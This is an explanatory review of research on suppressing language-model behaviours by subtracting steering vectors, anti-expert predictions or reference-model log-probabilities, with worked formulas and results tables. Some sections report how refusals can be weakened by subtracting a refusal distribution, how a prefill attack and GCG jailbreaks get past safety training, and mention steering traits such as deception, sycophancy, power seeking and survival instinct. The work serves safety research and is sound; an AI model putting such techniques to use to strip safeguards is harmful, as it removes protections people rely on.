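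Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy were among the traits that rose most, while resourcefulness, patience and other traits typical of a helpful assistant barely moved. Some of this difference comes from the scale, since a trait that starts at 90 can gain only 10 points. The natural traits would be more interesting for subtraction, but Zeng, Emami and Choi did not test negative steering strengths, so their results don't show whether subtraction would lower these defaults.

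The unmodified gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of "evil" replies, so there were no activations to average into a vector. A vector from a less restricted fine-tuned variant raised the original model's evil score to 62 at the best layer and strength. A developer who wants to subtract a behavior that a model refuses to demonstrate may likewise have to take the vector from a related model.

### Answers that move the wrong way

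Early tests mostly reported averages, which hide many failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined individual questions from 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, should be positive if adding the vector increases the behavior and subtracting it decreases the behavior.

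For several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, so subtracting the vector would tend to strengthen the behavior on those questions. Braun later found the same problem when adding vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Because the slope combines the effects of adding and subtracting the vector, it can also hide the fact that a behavior is easy to induce but hard to suppress.

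Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter marked the behavior, so that the vector would not simply encode "B minus A". Yet some datasets were still easier to steer when the answer matching the behavior was A, others when it was B, and many when it was "Yes" instead of "No". These biases affect how far steering moves the answer, unlike an ordinary preference for one letter, which affects the answer before steering. They explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

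Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors from the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They worked best where the model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is inconvenient because developers mostly want to steer a model to behave differently than it normally does.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one of the two models tended to be easy in the other, and Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Later comparisons suggest that the choice of model matters more than Tan and colleagues found. Of the 19 general personality and style traits that Zeng, Emami and Choi tested, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b.

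*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the widest range of models, up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It did not test CAA. Two of its three methods try to give a model the benefit of worked examples without putting them in the prompt. One uses a "function vector", which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and inserts it at one layer. The other replaces an activation with one from a prompt that contains examples. This replacement activation is called a "task vector", but it is unrelated to differences between weights.

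Da Silva and colleagues tested the methods on 11 word tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating. They counted how often each method reached at least 90% of the accuracy that the same model achieved with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors reached this threshold in 20% of the combinations of model and task with default settings, and in 52% after an extensive search over settings. The replacement method reached it in 35%. These figures are generous because they use the best layer for each combination. The experiments show that the best layer varies widely and that success in one or two models is weak evidence about the next one. They tested inducing a skill, so they don't show how often subtraction fails to remove a trait.

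### What predicts whether steering works?

Braun proposes two checks to predict whether a vector will work. Both use only the activations the vector was built from.

The first is agreement, which Braun measures by taking the cosine similarity between each pair's difference, h⁺ − h⁻, and the steering vector, then averaging over the pairs. The average is 1 if all the differences point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the steering vector represents none of them well. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest.

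The second check is separability. Braun measures each activation's position along the line through the two group means and computes a discriminability index:

d′ = (distance between the means) / (typical spread within a group)

Suppose the group means are 1 and −1. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap, but if it is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ each predicted a larger average effect and fewer answers moving the wrong way.

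Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, appear to find the opposite. They studied 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, using capital letters and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behavior, they built a vector at layer 15 from 200 examples and added it at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The correlation between "vector separation" and the average trait score was −0.045. With 50 behaviors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.25, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

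Comparing the measures resolves most of the conflict. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as the average difference in activations and in another as the difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. Neither accounts for spread. In the example above, the distance between the means is 2 in both cases, although only one pair of groups is well separated. Their own results also show that a raw difference can mislead. As they used more examples to build a vector, the raw difference shrank but steering improved, presumably because part of the difference in small samples was noise.

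The two studies also measured success differently. Braun recorded how much steering changed the model's answer, while Bas and Novak recorded the final trait score, which can be high for a trait the model already showed without steering. Their trait scores rose at low strengths and fell at higher ones, so a longer vector could pass the peak at a lower strength and have a lower average score.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) provide good evidence against another explanation, that Braun's predictors only work in the older Llama model. They tested six newer models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. They measured steerability as the slope that Tan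 and colleagues used, and its correlation with the ratio ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. The correlation was lowest in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used. Agreement between the individual differences predicted steerability nearly as well. The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 after they controlled for which layer they had steered, so differences between layers do not fully explain it.

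However, some of the correlation may be an artifact of vector length. CAA doesn't rescale its vectors, so a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength. Braun found that individual differences are about equally long in different datasets but cancel to different degrees when averaged. A dataset whose differences agree less therefore produces a shorter vector as well as a less accurate one. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would show how much each factor matters. Length can't explain all of the correlation, because Braun's measures also predicted whether an answer moves the right way, and length should have little effect on that.

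Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behavior. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. This supports the explanation that well-separated examples make steering work because they produce a vector that points in the right direction. But this is only a correlation, and activations in real models may not resemble the artificial ones.

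Low agreement or heavy overlap gives a developer good reason to doubt a vector before using it. High agreement and little overlap are weaker evidence that subtracting the vector will work, because Braun used only multiple-choice questions, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai, and neither study tested suppression separately from induction. A useful next experiment would be to apply their measures to the 50 behaviors Bas and Novak studied, subtract each vector, and record how much the trait score in free text falls.

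### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An alternative to subtracting a behavior is to tell the model not to show it. Panickssery and colleagues compared the two in Llama 2 13B Chat, using system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation). A discouraging prompt lowered the average probability of refusal only from 0.78 to 0.74. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.41. Subtraction alone lowered the probability more than the prompt alone for five of the seven behaviors, usually by a margin of less than 0.10. For survival instinct, the prompt did slightly better (0.26 against 0.28), and adding subtraction to it did not help.

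Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting as ways to induce behaviors, and the results depended heavily on the kind of behavior. For personality traits, steering Llama 3.1 8B gave an average trait score of 90.8, against 87.9 for prompting. For misaligned behaviors such as deception and power seeking, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. Steering did much worse than prompting for personas such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and for public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

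Bas and Novak think that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply the facts a model needs to play Marie Curie. This is plausible, though they steered only at layer 15, and another layer might have suited those behaviors better. Steering nearly tied with prompting on personality and misalignment, but it made replies far less coherent and relevant than prompting did. If they are right, subtraction should work better on a tendency to flatter than on a particular piece of knowledge, but they did not test subtraction.

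Fine-tuning is a stronger competitor to steering. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same questions they had used to build the steering vectors, and the model reached high accuracy on new questions of the same type. For three of the seven behaviors, steering the fine-tuned model could still increase or decrease the behavior further. For sycophancy, the effect of steering carried over from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, but the effect of fine-tuning did not. Steering also used less compute, taking under five minutes on one GPU compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning, though both need little at this scale.

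*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing steering methods. It focused on the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can use one of those directions as a steering vector without collecting contrasting pairs. Even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders on the benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reverse that result. When they used labeled examples to choose and name the directions, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's LoRA fine-tuning result. The poor earlier scores therefore seem to be due in large part to how researchers picked the directions. However, *AxBench* creates its example replies by having a language model answer an instruction while working in a given concept, so a method that does well on the benchmark may still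 be poor at keeping a concept out of a reply.

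## Can an unwanted behavior be removed by subtracting another model's predictions?

Steering changes the computation inside a model. Researchers can instead correct the model's predictions by subtracting those of an anti-expert, a second model trained to show the unwanted behavior. This can make toxic text much rarer, and in one experiment it almost completely blocked a simple attack on a model's safety training. But careless subtraction turns fluent text into gibberish, and much of the work on this method has gone into preventing that.

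### Subtracting an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combine the anti-expert's predictions with those of two other models: the base model, whose behavior they want to change, and an expert, which they fine-tune on similar text without the unwanted behavior. At every step, all three read the text so far and compute logits for the next token: z (base), z⁺ (expert) and z⁻ (anti-expert). A program then draws the token from

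softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The contrast is z⁻ − z⁺, so adding z⁺ − z⁻ subtracts it, and α is the strength. (A negative α makes the behavior more common, which can help researchers find rare failures.) Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the same rule in terms of probabilities is

new probability ∝ p × (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program still has to divide the results by their sum to get probabilities. If the expert gives a token twice the probability that the anti-expert does, the rule doubles the token's weight at α = 1 and quadruples it at α = 2.

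A developer who has no expert can use the base model in its place. Setting z⁺ = z gives

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens and α = 1. Each token's weight is then p²/p⁻:

| Token | Base model | Anti-expert | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3125 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

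The first token, to which the anti-expert gives a high probability, goes from most likely to least likely. The second token goes from 1.5 to 2.25 times as likely as the third, although the anti-expert gives both the same probability. The factor 1 + α amplifies the base model's differences between tokens wherever the anti-expert has no difference to offset them.

### What a matched expert cancels

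Liu and colleagues tested both forms on GPT-2 Large with α = 2. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. They sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts, scored their toxicity with Perspective API, and measured how well a larger GPT-2 model predicted the continuations.

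| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25 |
| Expert writing by itself | 0.464 | 41 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32 |

The anti-expert alone removed most of the toxicity but made the text much less fluent. Adding the expert improved both toxicity and fluency, because it cancels the comment-section style that the anti-expert learned along with the abuse. Suppose "lol" has a probability of 0.01 under the base model and 0.05 under both fine-tuned models. With the anti-expert alone, the ratio p/p⁻ is 0.2, so at α = 2 the subtraction cuts this harmless word's weight to 4% of its original value. With the expert, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ is 1 and the weight doesn't change. The expert also cancels the large and pointless boost that the anti-expert alone would give to a formal word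 that commenters rarely use.

The expert helped little by itself. The chance of a toxic continuation was still 0.464 when it generated the text alone, so most of the benefit comes from the difference between the two fine-tuned models. This is the matched control that "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" did not try for weights.

The other results from 2021 are mostly encouraging. Fine-tuning the pair on only about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text took around three minutes on one GPU and reduced toxicity to about the level of the best earlier method. The same GPT-2 experts also reduced GPT-3 Ada's chance of producing a toxic continuation from 0.515 to 0.111, even though Liu and colleagues could access that model only through OpenAI's interface. Human raters noticed less of a difference. They judged the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than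 they judged it more toxic, probably in part because most continuations of harmless openings were inoffensive anyway.

Subtraction alone also gives little guidance about what should replace the unwanted behavior. Liu and colleagues took openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25 and tried to make the continuations positive. Combining a model fine-tuned on positive movie reviews with an anti-expert fine-tuned on negative ones made 36% of the continuations positive, while using the anti-expert alone made 4% positive. The anti-expert alone was applied at a lower strength (2.0 against 3.2), which may account for part of the gap, but text can also stop being negative without becoming positive. This matters less for toxicity, where almost any civil continuation will do.

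DExperts reduced toxicity by less in a later test. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, reran DExperts as a rival to their own method, using prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, and the Detoxify classifier:

| Model | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.48 | 17.5 → 18.1 |
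| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.45 | 7.5 → 10.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.60 | 16.7 → 26.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.29 | 10.7 → 28.2 |

The prompts and classifier differ from those used in 2021, so the smaller effect doesn't show that the original result was wrong. In the table, the models whose toxicity fell by a larger proportion also lost more fluency. Toxicity fell by half only in Falcon-7B, whose perplexity more than doubled.

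### Why a log-ratio is not enough

An anti-expert doesn't have to be specially trained. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, simply used a small model from the same family as the main one. Small models repeat themselves and wander off the subject more than large ones do, so subtracting a small model's predictions should reduce these faults in the large model's text. Their score for each token is a log-ratio, a quantity that preference training uses as a reward:

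score = log p_large − log p_small

In one example, the large model favors repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu", which have already appeared. The small model favors repeating them even more strongly, so the highest score among the sensible candidates goes to "1961". This is a correct continuation, but the large model gives it a probability of only 0.1.

Unlike the DExperts rule, this score has no separate term for how likely the token was in the first place, which causes two kinds of error. The token "NetMessage" makes no sense in the same sentence. The large model gives it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are close to zero, but the first is almost 40,000 times the second, so "NetMessage" gets a score of about 10.6, higher than any sensible word.

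The opposite error is to give obviously correct tokens low scores. The models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher. A small model predicts most grammar and spelling correctly, and the log-ratio is close to zero wherever the large model assigns a similar probability.

Keeping the base model's probability in the formula, as DExperts does, helps only at low strengths. With the base model as its own expert, the weight of a token at strength α is p^(1+α)/(p⁻)^α. For "NetMessage", this is about 0.0001 at α = 1, which is mostly harmless. At α = 2 it is about 4.2, which exceeds the weight of 1 for a token to which both models assign probability 1. DExperts avoids this problem by keeping only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities under the base model add up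 to at least 0.9 before it applies the contrast.

### What the plausibility constraint repairs

Li and colleagues use a different cutoff, the plausibility constraint. A token is eligible only if

p_large(token) ≥ β × p_large(most likely token)

With β set to 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as likely as the large model's most likely token. "NetMessage" falls far below this cutoff, while "1961" passes. In the "unicorn" case, the cutoff is 0.099 and all the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.01, so "orn" is the only token left and is chosen despite its low score.

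The constraint is essential: when Li and colleagues removed it from a system built on GPT-2 XL, the output's perplexity rose from 17.77 to about 200,000. With the constraint, the method worked well for its original purpose. On average across their tests, human evaluators preferred its text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws tokens at random from the most likely ones.

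However, the constraint also prevents subtraction from removing bad behavior that the main model is confident about. If the top token has probability p, the others share 1 − p, and none of them can reach the cutoff once p exceeds 1/(1 + β), which is about 0.91 when β = 0.1. A model that gives an insult a probability of 0.95 will therefore write the insult, however strongly a developer subtracts. Lowering β gives subtraction more room but also lets in less plausible tokens.

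The constraint also doesn't make up for a badly chosen second model. Contrastive decoding still ranks the eligible tokens by the log-ratio alone, so the second model must be worse in the particular way that the developer wants to avoid. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a small summarization model gave worse summaries than ordinary decoding, because the small model's preferred summaries were already good. A very crude model, which predicts each word from the previous two, was also a poor choice because its mistakes were too unlike the large model's.

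### Subtracting a less safe model

For safety, the natural anti-expert is a version of the same model without safeguards. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the logits of an "uncensored" variant, which they had also instructed to obey every command, from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As the strength of the subtraction rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. On questions that the model had already answered safely, response quality, measured as the model's win rate against GPT-4o with GPT-4o as the judge, fell from 64.5% to almost zero.

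The formula explains much of this collapse. Hu and colleagues used z − αz⁻, without the factor 1 + α. Where the two models agree, z⁻ equals z and the result is (1 − α)z. At α = 0.5 this halves every logit there, which makes token choice more random. At α = 1 all the logits are zero, so every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The form (1 + α)z − αz⁻ would instead give back z. Shao and colleagues note that the extra factor is there to separate the strength of the contrast from the overall scale of the logits. Hu and colleagues also describe no plausibility constraint, and at α = 1 their formula is the bare log-ratio. Their result is a good reason to be wary of this version of the method, but it is only weak evidence about better versions.

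Their remedy was to subtract only when necessary. A separate classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. If it detects harmful text, the program deletes the last 40 tokens and rewrites them with subtraction, up to five times. At α = 1, this lowered the share of harmful replies to 4.57%, with a quality score of 49.63. Rewriting without subtraction gave 10.06% and 58.34, so subtraction helped reduce harmful replies. But only about one reply in eight was harmful to begin with, so a loss of almost 9 points across all replies suggests that the rewritten ones became much worse.

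A simpler method, which needs no second language model to subtract, did at least as well. When the program had the model criticize its own draft before continuing, 4.53% of replies were harmful and quality was 55.95. All these safety figures are somewhat too favorable because the classifier that triggered the rewriting also judged the final replies, so any harmful text it missed the first time could count as safe.

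Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got a much better trade-off in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* by subtracting the predictions of the safe model's own base model, the version before instruction and safety training. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each step, they found the tokens that the base model favored more than the instruct model did and lowered each token's score in proportion to the difference. When an attacker wrote the first four tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue (a prefill attack), subtraction lowered the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%.

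Damage to other abilities was small on the nine reported benchmarks. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 68.0 to 66.8. The largest drop was on ToxiGen, from 53.3 to 48.6, and several scores rose slightly.

Bach and colleagues' explanation is that safety training changes a model's predictions most at the beginning of a reply, where a refusal normally starts, and less further on. A prefill skips the beginning, but subtracting the base model's predictions enlarges the difference that remains at later positions. Before the subtraction, the KL divergence between the two models (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to 0.5 later on. Afterward, it fell from about 10 to 6.

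Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so they show little about how well the model writes after such a large change, and none measures refusals of harmless requests. The tokens the base model favored were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. The contrast evidently includes every difference between a chat assistant and a raw text predictor, not only differences in safety.

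### Subtracting a prompt

The two sets of logits in these formulas don't have to come from two models. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a family of methods that includes DExperts, contrastive decoding, and contrasts between two prompts or between the same prompt with and without a supporting document. It defines the family by a formula equivalent to (1 + α)z − αz⁻.

ROSE, a method from 2024, runs one model with its normal prompt and again with a "reverse" prompt that asks for bad behavior, then subtracts the second set of predictions. It needs no fine-tuning and no toxic data. Si and colleagues tested it on four models, with very uneven results:

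| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% → 82.5% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 99.0% | 23.7% → 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% → 83.0% | 45.4% → 28.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% → 70.0% | 63.8% → 48.8% |

A method meant to increase safety made both Llama 3.1 models refuse harmful requests less often. Si and colleagues suspect that the reverse prompt fails to make these models give unsafe replies. If the models still refuse under that prompt, their predictions give refusal words high probability, and subtracting those predictions makes refusal less likely.

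Their results under attack fit this explanation. When an automated attack called GCG modified the prompts to get past the safeguards, ROSE lowered the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse from 58% to 14%. The attack may have produced the unsafe predictions that the reverse prompt alone could not. But Si and colleagues detected refusals by matching stock phrases, so some of the measured changes could be in wording rather than in whether the model refused.

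As side effects, ROSE raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and lowered accuracy on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, in all four models. It also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU to near the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who measured only refusals and truthfulness in Mistral 7B would have considered ROSE a clear success and missed the drop in BBQ accuracy.

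### When one sign cannot serve both purposes

Sometimes the unwanted behavior is refusal. A model may refuse to explain how to kill an opponent in the video game *Call of Duty* because the question contains the word "kill". Subtracting a tendency to refuse should help with such questions, but it also weakens refusals that developers want to keep.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the tendency to refuse by running the model with and without the title's five words as a system prompt. It turns the difference between the two sets of logits into a probability distribution concentrated on refusal words such as "Sorry". For the *Call of Duty* question, Qwen3-8B originally had a 60.8% probability of starting its answer with "I" (as in "I'm sorry"), 0.87% with "Kill" and 0.41% with "Sure". Subtracting the refusal distribution raised "Kill" to 90% and "Sure" to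 almost 10%.

The result in this example also depends heavily on the plausibility constraint. At the usual β of 0.1, a token would need a probability of at least 6.1% to be eligible, which would exclude both helpful openings. Qi and colleagues lower β to 0.01, and "Kill" just qualifies. They couldn't remove the constraint altogether, because at β = 0 a question about killing time at an airport produced the reply "Airort delays K".

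Their method decides at each step whether to add or subtract the refusal distribution. It adds when two conditions hold: the model's most likely token is the same with and without the refusal prompt, and the model without the prompt is at least 90% as confident in its top token as the model with it. For a plainly harmful request, the model would refuse anyway, so the two versions tend to agree. For a harmless question that merely sounds dangerous, they agree less, and the method subtracts. These are the average refusal rates for Llama3-8B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B:

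| Rule | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.52% | 99.48% |
| Always add | 48.04% | 99.85% |
| Always subtract | 14.83% | 97.48% |
| Adaptive | 19.16% | 99.55% |

Always subtracting halved the needless refusals but raised the share of harmful requests that got past the models from about 0.5% to 2.5%. Always adding had the opposite problem. The adaptive rule kept about two-thirds of the benefit of subtraction with no measurable loss of safety. Under this rule, Gemma2-9B still refused 63% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, the hardest of the three test sets.

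These tests used direct harmful requests. The adaptive rule might do worse against jailbreaks because it relies on the model's own tendency to refuse. An attack that weakens that tendency could make the two versions' predictions diverge, and the method would then subtract refusal when refusal is most needed. Testing the rule on successful jailbreaks would show whether this happens.

### The cost of a second set of predictions

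All these methods need extra computation while the model writes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write a continuation of up to 20 tokens. Adding an anti-expert of the same size raised this to 0.248 seconds, and adding both an expert and an anti-expert raised it to 0.334. A pair of the smallest GPT-2 models took 0.186 seconds and reduced toxicity slightly more than the large pair, though the text was less fluent. Separate models also take up memory. ROSE avoids most of this extra memory use by running the same weights twice, but it still raised Llama 2 7B's average time per answer from 8.62 to 19.31 seconds. Qi and colleagues kept the increase to between 2% and 5% by intervening only in the first ten tokens of a reply, which usually determine whether the model answers or refuses.

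The two models must also share a vocabulary, as Shao and colleagues state for contrastive decoding. Subtraction works token by token, so the 500th logit has to refer to the same piece of text for both models. Models from one family often share a vocabulary, but a developer can't directly subtract a Llama model's logits from a Qwen model's. The developer also needs access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide. For GPT-3, Liu and colleagues could see only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they had to choose among those.

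Subtraction can be used to prepare training data, which avoids running the second model every time the main model is used. Shao and colleagues have a model rewrite toxic text while subtracting a small toxic model's predictions from its own, then fine-tune other models on the result. Before fine-tuning, GPT2-XL had a 0.54 chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. Fine-tuning on text rewritten with a prompt alone lowered this to 0.48, and adding subtraction to the rewriting lowered it to 0.26. The benefit depended on the sizes of the models. With a toxic model of 0.5 billion parameters, subtraction improved the text from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter, made it worse for a rewriter the same size as the toxic model, and had almost no effect for a 7-billion-parameter rewriter.

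## What does the reference model subtract in preference training?

Preference training also compares the log-probabilities of two models, but does so during training. Its objective subtracts the frozen reference model's log-probabilities from those of the model being trained. This keeps the model close to its starting point, including the behaviors developers dislike, even though the formula resembles subtracting an anti-expert. Only the reward or the preference data can make an unwanted behavior less likely.

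### The penalty and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model gives each reply y a score, r(y). Developers then train the language model to maximize

average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a given prompt, π(y) is the probability of the whole reply under the model in training, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over replies that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty.

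The best possible π has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β(log π*(y) − log π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

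The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

The equation for r(y) also shows that the log-ratio, log π* − log π_ref, equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. In preference training, the reward specifies this contrast and training creates it, whereas with task vectors and steering vectors, researchers measure a contrast and then subtract it.

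Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and the reference model gives the bad one a probability of 20%. The odds of bad against good are then 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies these odds by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the good answer's reward minus the bad one's.

| Reward gap | β | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 8.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.3% |
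| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001% |

If the answers get equal rewards, the bad answer's probability stays at 20% for any β. The penalty treats all of the reference model's habits alike, so training leaves a behavior unchanged if the reward model doesn't score it lower. Even a large reward gap can't reduce the bad answer's probability to exactly zero, because the formula multiplies the reference model's probability by a positive number.

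The reference model can also outweigh the reward. If it gives the bad answer a probability of 99%, a reward gap of 1 in favor of the good answer lowers that only to 93% at β = 0.5. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state that the optimum still favors the bad answer if the reference's log-odds for it are larger than the reward gap divided by β. In this example, the log-odds are 4.6 and the gap divided by β is 2.

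### What the reference cancels in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses the log-ratio to avoid training a separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, in which the probability that people prefer reply w to reply l is

σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

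DPO replaces each reward with β times the log-ratio plus β log Z. Because both replies answer the same prompt, β log Z cancels. Without this cancellation the method would be impractical, since computing Z means summing over every possible reply. The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref))

Δ is log π(w) − log π(l), the margin by which the model in training favors the preferred reply w over the rejected reply l. Δ_ref is the same margin under the reference model.

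Subtracting Δ_ref cancels whatever made one reply more likely than the other before training. Suppose the preferred reply is a detailed answer and the rejected one is a curt insult, with log-probabilities of −120 and −15. The margin is −105, mostly because longer texts have lower probabilities. The reference has the same margin, so the difference starts at zero and DPO measures only what training has changed. A matched expert cancels the style of comment sections in much the same way.

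The gradient shows most clearly that the reference does not remove anything itself. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

βσ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)) × (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l))

The expression in the second pair of parentheses raises the preferred reply's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The reference's log-probabilities are fixed, so they have no gradient. They appear only in the factor in front, which sets the size of the step. The insult becomes less likely because someone labeled it as the worse reply, while the reference determines how soon the steps shrink. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

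Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF no longer have the same objective when the reference model strongly favors the bad answer. This seems too strong, because the substitution above is valid whichever answer π* favors. With unlimited data that fits the Bradley–Terry model, DPO would reach the same optimum as RLHF, including the 93% in the example. But if a dataset labels each pair only once, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin gets. The result of training then depends on how quickly the steps shrink.

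DPO also doesn't specify what should replace the rejected reply. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two replies, it can fall while both become less likely, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes. The margin uses log probabilities, so lowering the rejected reply's probability can widen it more than raising the preferred reply's. Raising a preferred reply from 10% to 100% adds only 2.3 to the margin, which is the maximum, while lowering a rejected reply from 10% to 0.01% adds 6.9 and can continue indefinitely. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, and the rejected reply's falls more. The lost probability goes to replies that are neither preferred nor rejected in the data, and the practical consequences are still unclear.

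### Changing β after training

Because the log-ratio is proportional to 1/β, multiplying it by a number λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

π_ref(y) × (π*(y)/π_ref(y))^λ ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(λr(y)/β)

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to try different values of β without retraining. At each step, a program combines the two models' logits and draws the next token from

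softmax(λz_aligned + (1 − λ)z_ref)

This is the DExperts rule with the reference as both base model and anti-expert. In the two-answer example, a model trained at β = 0.5 gives the bad answer 3.3% of the time. Setting λ = 5 has the same effect as training at β = 0.1 and lowers this to 0.001%, while λ = 0 restores the original 20%. The formula is exact for whole replies but only approximate when applied token by token, because choosing each token separately ignores the reward its possible continuations would earn.

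The approximation worked well when Liu and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a T5-Large model at β = 0.1, realigned it using values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and compared the results with models retrained at the corresponding values of β. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries for 1,000 test inputs. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even at λ above 1, and some values of β below 0.1 gave better summaries than the original model's. The method is most useful for finding a good β before retraining, because it has to run both the reference model and the trained model to generate text.

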